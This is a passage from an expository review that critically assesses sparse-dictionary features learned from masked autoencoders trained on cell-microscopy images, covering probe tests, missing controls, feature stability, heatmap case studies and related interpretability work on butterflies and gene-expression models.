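The encoder's layers use roughly the same coordinates, so the same split makes sense in earlier layers. The decoder already produced a rough image from the vectors of intermediate layers, and later layers refined it. The part in the 512 dimensions therefore holds a rough version of the image.

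They then trained probes for genetic perturbations on each part. At every layer, probes on the part that the decoder never receives did as well as probes on the whole vector. Probes on the part that the decoder does receive did much worse, even worse than probes on a random 512-dimensional subspace, so its small size can't explain the result. The researchers infer that the network keeps biological concepts in a kind of working memory, as linear directions that its layers read while processing the image.

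The experiment is good evidence of where the information lies but weaker evidence that the network uses it, because a probe can find information that no later layer uses. Training doesn't directly penalize unused information in dimensions the decoder ignores. The part of the vector that the decoder doesn't receive is also more than twice as large as the rest, and a random subspace of the same size (1,152 dimensions) might have matched the whole vector too. The experiment also tests whole subspaces, so it would give the same result whether or not the network used any of ICFL's 8,192 directions.

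An intervention would test more directly whether the model uses a feature. A researcher could remove the feature's direction from the vectors at layer 33, run the remaining layers, and check whether the predicted patches change as the feature's interpretation implies. Donhauser and colleagues note that such experiments support linear concepts in language models, but that little comparable evidence exists for masked autoencoders. A practical obstacle is that the dictionary describes crop averages, so the researcher would have to decide how to spread the change over the individual patches.

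### Missing checks

The selectivity scores would be easier to interpret if Donhauser and colleagues had also reported results for shuffled labels, an untrained network and repeated training runs.

Shuffling the labels and counting the selective features again would show how many appear by chance. The siRNA task has only about 71 samples per perturbation, so chance can make a feature look selective. A feature that is active in 10% of images regardless of the gene would exceed a selectivity of 0.1 for four or five of the 1,138 perturbations, but would almost never exceed 0.2. Most ICFL features are active less often than this, which makes such errors less likely, but the 681 features above 0.1 probably still include some that got there by chance. The 141 above 0.2 are much less likely to have done so. Chance matters little for the gene groups, which have about 1,500 samples each. For them,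 it would be more useful to shuffle the labels within each experiment, to show how much of the selectivity comes from batch effects.

Comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the result depends on what the MAE has learned. Random weights still pass on differences in brightness and cell density, and a dictionary might turn these into features that are selective for cell types or batches. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, found that this concern is justified for some microscopy networks. They measured how many known gene relationships appear among the 5% most similar gene pairs in RxRx3-core. Untrained vision transformers did about as well as trained ones, including OpenPhenom, a public masked autoencoder for cell images. A single layer of random filters was also competitive.

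MAE-L and MAE-G recovered about 1.5 times as many relationships as the trained and untrained baselines. Valence Labs, which helped develop these models and employs one of the study's authors, attributes MAE-G's lead to scale, training on similar data and the training recipe. MAE-G's result makes it unlikely that its representations reflect only brightness and density. But Svatko and colleagues tested representations, not sparse features, and couldn't compare the layers of the two networks because the weights are private. It remains unknown how many of the selective features would also appear in a dictionary for an untrained MAE-G.

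Repeated training runs matter because dictionary learning starts from random directions and can learn different features from one run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same language-model data in the same order, changing only the random starting point. They matched features one to one between two runs and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of features in the small model Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and many of these were easy to interpret, so a feature with a clear meaning may still not reappear in another run.

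The overlap shrank as the dictionary grew or as more features were active at once, and grew with longer training. TopK SAEs were less stable than an older design that penalizes the total size of the weights. In the 2026 version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest that the abrupt cutoff between kept and discarded features may be one reason. ICFL has such a cutoff in every round, and its random resets add another source of variation. But it has no encoder that could settle into a poor solution. ICFL could therefore be more or less stable than a TopK SAE.

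Feature stability may depend heavily on how many features are active. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. ICFL's limit of 100 lies between the first two settings, although the figures come from other models and another algorithm. The same study also tested a way to predict stability without several runs. Ranking features by six statistics from a single run placed a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% when ranking by how often each feature was active.

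An unstable feature can still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature contributes little. Together, the unstable features cover low-dimensional subspaces that recur from run to run, but each run divides them into different features. If this also happens with cell images, probe accuracy could stay the same across runs while the individual features a biologist examines change.

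## What individual features show, and whether this is discovery

Selectivity scores show which labels a feature is associated with, but not what it represents in the images. To find out, Donhauser and colleagues picked about a dozen features, looked at the crops that align most closely with each feature direction, and mapped which parts of those crops produce the alignment.

### How the heatmaps work

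Averaging a crop's patch vectors discards their positions, so the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the feature direction and each 8-by-8-pixel patch's vector. They drew the results as a heatmap in which well-aligned patches are bright.

Comparing single patches with a direction learned from averages makes sense because averaging is linear. If w is the feature direction, x₁ to x₁₀₂₄ are the patch vectors and x̄ is their average, then

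w · x̄ = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · x₁₀₂₄) / 1024.

A crop therefore aligns strongly with w when many of its patches do, or when a few align very strongly. Cosine similarity divides by the length of each patch vector, so heatmap values show which patches align with w but don't add up exactly to the crop's score.

A patch can be bright without the feature being active, because ICFL gives a feature a weight only if the search selects its direction, and it may select other directions that explain the same part of the vector. By layer 33 of MAE-G, the attention blocks have also mixed information from the rest of the crop into the vector for each 64-pixel patch, so a patch of empty background can carry information about the cells around it.

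### Cell shapes and single genes

The easiest features to interpret concern cell shape and crowding. Some directions align with long, spindle-shaped cells, and one direction's heatmaps are brightest along the stretched-out part of each cell. Another direction aligns with densely packed cells whose nuclei lie close together. Yet another aligns with small, bright, isolated cells that consist almost entirely of nucleus, while the crops at its opposite end contain large cells with several nuclei.

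Another feature seems to mark an enlarged region of endoplasmic reticulum and nucleoli around the nucleus. Its heatmaps stay focused on the cells even where a light artifact disturbs the image. This is reassuring because encoding such artifacts would help a network trained to predict pixels. Two other features both seem to mark unusually large cells with spread-out actin. The dictionary may have split one concept in two, or the features may differ in a way that the example images don't show.

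For five single-gene knockouts, Donhauser and colleagues also compared the heatmap with the brightness of each color channel to see which part of the cell the direction aligns with.

| Gene | What the gene helps with | Where the heatmap is bright | Correlation with the channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPA-1 | Keeping mitochondria in shape | Outlying regions with enlarged mitochondria | Mitochondria 0.41 |
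| ALG-3 | Modifying proteins in the endoplasmic reticulum | Endoplasmic reticulum and RNA | Endoplasmic reticulum 0.63, RNA 0.63, membrane 0.24, actin 0.16 |
| TSC-2 | Controlling cell size | Where the cell membrane fades or is absent | Membrane and Golgi −0.71, mitochondria −0.49, actin −0.43 |
| PLK-1 | Cell division | Areas without cells | Strongly negative in all channels |
| TMED-2 | Transporting proteins within the cell | Areas without cells | Strongly negative in all channels |

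ALG-3 is the most convincing case because its heatmap correlates much more strongly with the compartment where the protein works than with the membrane or actin. The correlation for OPA-1 is weaker, which the researchers attribute to an abnormal image background, and they base their interpretation mainly on looking at the image.

The researchers interpret the TSC-2 result as a signal of cell size in the membrane channel. But the correlations with mitochondria and actin are negative too. The membrane also extends farthest from the center of the cell, so its absence is the best marker of empty space. The TSC-2 direction may therefore resemble those for PLK-1 and TMED-2, which the researchers say are harder to interpret and probably reflect low cell density. In that case, three of the five examples mainly show that a knockout leaves more of the well empty. Many unrelated knockouts could do that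 by killing cells or stopping them from dividing.

The researchers already knew what each gene does, and they judged its heatmap partly by whether it fit that knowledge. They describe the additional examples in their appendix as purely qualitative. These examples can show that readable features exist, but not how common such features are among the thousands of live ones.

### The adherens junctions study

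One feature was tested more closely and quantitatively. It correlates strongly with knockouts of genes for adherens junctions, the structures that attach neighboring cells to each other and connect their membranes to the internal skeleton. Cells without working junctions become small, round, bright and isolated, while cells that CRISPR failed to edit stay flat and spread out, and still extend toward their neighbors. A label for the whole well can't distinguish the two kinds of cell, and the dictionary was trained without labels for individual cells.

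Donhauser and colleagues took five of the eight images that align most strongly with the feature direction. An expert counted the cells, classified each as perturbed or control-like, and outlined them by hand. The team looked at the heatmaps and scored each cell as bright or dark only after the expert had finished.

| Image | Cells | Perturbed | Control-like | Control-like and dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
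| A | 28 | 22 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 34 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 20 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 23 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| E | 19 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 124 | 93 | 31 | 27 |

In the heatmaps, 27 of the 31 control-like cells (87%) were dark, and all 93 perturbed cells were bright. The heatmaps therefore matched the expert's labels for 120 of 124 cells, compared with 93 if every cell were labeled perturbed.

The dark control-like cells are more informative than the perfect score on perturbed cells, because the images came from the top of the ranking for this direction. A crop usually ranks that high because most of its patches align with the direction, so brightness is normal in these images. Chance can't plausibly explain why 27 of the 31 control-like cells were dark but none of the perturbed cells were. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Even if the 31 cells were independent, a 95% confidence interval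 for the 87% would run from about 71% to 95%, and cells in the same image are not independent.

Scoring a cell as bright or dark also involves judgment, which may be influenced by seeing the cell's shape. To avoid this, the researchers used the outlines to divide the images into perturbed cells, control-like cells and background, and compared the alignment values directly with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to rank above those in another. Alignment values were significantly higher in perturbed cells than in control-like cells (p < 0.0001). The p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence because neighboring patches resemble each other, but the direction of the difference matches the manual count.

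The same test found no significant difference between perturbed cells and background, so a biologist with only the feature's heatmap couldn't tell a perturbed cell from an empty patch. Donhauser and colleagues explain that control wells are usually dense, so exposed background is part of the effect of losing adherens junctions. They also point to bright rings around the compact cells, where a normal cell would have actin, and suggest that the feature represents this missing actin.

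That reading fits all three groups, because spread-out actin is present in the control-like cells but not in the background or around shrunken cells. If it is right, though, a simple measurement, such as how far actin extends from each nucleus, might sort the cells equally well. The researchers did not compare the heatmaps with such a measurement. They also did not apply the heatmap test to sparse wells of control cells, which would show whether the direction aligns with lost junctions specifically or with any image that contains few cells.

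### The argument for discovery

Donhauser and colleagues hope that dictionary learning can help biologists understand differences between cells that are hard to see. For it to produce discoveries in this way, four things have to be true:

1. The network encodes differences that experts miss.
2. Sparse features isolate those differences from one another.
3. Experts can work out what the features stand for.
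4. What they conclude is both true and new to biology.

The accuracy of the siRNA probes is good indirect support for the first premise, since it would be remarkable for a person to match it by looking at the images. But the researchers did not test experts on the same task.

The second premise holds for cell types and some strong perturbations. It holds least well for the subtle changes that experts are most likely to miss, which is why the researchers call their features "clearly incomplete". They leave open whether the dictionary or the network causes this incompleteness.

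The examples support the third premise for a handful of features, but that premise is in tension with the first. An expert can interpret a feature for spindle-shaped cells at a glance because such cells are easy to see, so the feature doesn't capture a difference that experts miss. A feature that does capture an invisible difference may look meaningless in the images that activate it most strongly. To interpret it, a biologist would need other evidence, such as images made with a different dye or a measurement of gene activity.

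Nothing in the paper supports the fourth premise. The researchers checked their interpretations of the features against what biologists already knew about the genes. This kind of check can't confirm a new finding, because a correct but surprising interpretation would look like a mistake. Confirming a new finding would take another experiment. For example, a biologist could use a feature to predict that an unstudied gene affects cell junctions, then disable the gene and stain the junctions directly.

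### From "unknown" to "meaningful" concepts

The stated aim became more modest over time. Donhauser and colleagues asked in their 2024 NeurIPS workshop abstract whether dictionary learning can "discover unknown concepts", and they kept that question in their February 2025 preprint. In the final ICML abstract, they instead explored whether the method can "extract meaningful concepts", and they called discovery "a promising new direction". They still mentioned previously unknown concepts in the body of the final paper, but as something the heatmaps might help to uncover. The new wording fits the evidence better, since biologists could already name the concepts reported in the paper.

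Hartford has continued to present this research. In November 2025 he gave a seminar at the University of Manchester, *Scaling Biological Representation Learning and Experimental Design*, on masked autoencoders for microscopy, the recovery of known biological structure, and interpretability techniques. In December he gave a talk at a workshop on causality in science, titled *Dissecting the Causal Anatomy of a Virtual Cell* (Hartford, 2025).

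"Unknown" can also have a weaker meaning than "new to science". Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say beforehand that it will answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For instance, someone studying news headlines knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks.

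Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain why sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on language models. When researchers already know the concept they want, simpler methods often do better. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, on 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers trained on sparse features did not outperform classifiers trained on the original representations. Peng and colleagues argue that this is unsurprising, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original. A dictionary's advantage is that it supplies candidate concepts when nobody knows what to look for.

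A candidate concept can also come from an unreliable feature. Once a researcher has put the concept into words, they can label the data for it directly and test whether it predicts the outcome without the feature. In the adherens junctions study, this would mean measuring the spread of actin in new images and testing whether it separates these knockouts from others.

The argument is weaker for cell images than for text. A language model can describe what a set of headlines has in common and then label thousands more, but a biologist may be unable to describe what a set of cell images shares. A list of candidate concepts also leaves out any that the dictionary failed to capture, which is a particular concern for subtle perturbations. Peng and colleagues do not discuss the cell-image work, so their argument is relevant to its purpose but not to its results.

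### Tests of rediscovery

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) cite the cell-image paper as related work with a similar aim, but they did not reproduce its experiments. They used DINOv3, a general-purpose image network trained without labels, to test whether sparse autoencoders could recover traits that experts had already catalogued.

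The first tests used everyday scenes in which people had marked objects such as toilets and roads. A class of object counted as recovered if a single feature picked out its image patches with an average precision of at least 0.3. A basic sparse autoencoder recovered 26% of the classes, compared with 8% for PCA and 3% for a standard clustering method, and a better design recovered 58%. On fish photographs, the better design recovered seven of ten body parts. Parts that covered few patches were harder to recover, so rare effects in cells may also be hard to find.

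The test closest to scientific practice used butterflies of the genus *Heliconius*, in which different species have evolved almost identical wings. The researchers trained on 24,800 images and ranked features by how well they separated two look-alike subspecies. Each image's score was the feature's highest value on any patch. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images and U is the number of cross-subspecies pairs in which the first image scores higher, their measure is

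2 × |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|,

which is 0 when the feature is useless and 1 when it separates the subspecies perfectly. They call this selectivity too, but unlike the measure used for the cell images, it takes account of the size of the feature.

A butterfly expert among the coauthors then examined the top five features for each of three pairs. For every pair, the highest-ranked feature and 60% to 100% of the top five matched known distinguishing traits, such as the fringe of the hindwing. One highly ranked image turned out to show a butterfly assigned to the wrong species, a small example of a feature revealing something the researchers had not put in.

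These results support the idea that a ranking can help an expert quickly find features worth examining. Butterflies are an easier case than knockouts, though, because the expert could compare the features with a list of traits visible on the wings. Beattie and colleagues say that finding previously unknown phenomena remains future work.

### How many features an expert can read

Claye and colleagues studied gene-expression models using random samples rather than hand-picked examples. They drew 20 features at random from each of two sparse autoencoders, and 20 individual neurons from each of the two underlying models, scGPT and scVI. An immunologist tried to interpret all of them without knowing which were which.

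To help the expert, they identified the genes that drive each feature. They took the ten cells in which the feature was strongest and, for each cell, found the three most similar cells in which it was inactive. They then replaced the expression of one gene at a time with its value in the similar cells and measured how much the feature fell. This shows which inputs the feature depends on, not just which ones correlate with it.

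The expert found the features easier to interpret than the neurons, and recognized some as cell types and others as processes such as the secretion of signaling molecules. But nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the expert or an automatic comparison with known pathways. Claye and colleagues suggest that current biological knowledge may be too limited to explain some of them. Those would be the most interesting features for discovery, but an expert cannot tell them from noise just by looking. The study had only one expert, did not involve images, and did not cite the cell-image paper, so the proportion of uninterpreted features may be different for microscopy models.

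### Features the network uses but that don't explain regulation

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran the kind of intervention that is missing for the cell-image networks. He trained TopK SAEs on every layer of two gene-expression models, Geneformer and scGPT. Geneformer alone yielded 82,525 live features, about half of which matched a known pathway, process or interaction.

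For 50 of the matched features in Geneformer, he set the feature to zero at layer 11, ran the remaining layers, and measured how the output changed. The change was typically 2.4 times as large for genes related to the feature's label as for other genes, and more than twice as large for 30 of the 50 features. This is evidence that the model uses these features. The same test on scGPT showed no such effect, possibly because he had to replace the real expression values with a constant.

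He then examined 100 gene knockdowns, and at least one Geneformer feature changed significantly in 92 of them. For 48 of the genes, which encode transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off), he checked whether the features that changed were related to the genes each factor is known to control. They were related for only 3 of the 48. Training the autoencoder on cells from more tissues raised this to 5, but the 5 included none of the original 3.

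Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents which genes tend to be active together but contains little information about which genes control which. The database of known targets is far from complete, so the test probably missed some correct responses, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a low number. He doesn't cite the cell-image paper, and his test can't be repeated directly on the MAEs because they take in pixels rather than genes. Their features could still have the same limitation. A feature might respond reliably to the changes a knockout causes in cells, and even affect the network's output, without showing how the gene produced those changes.
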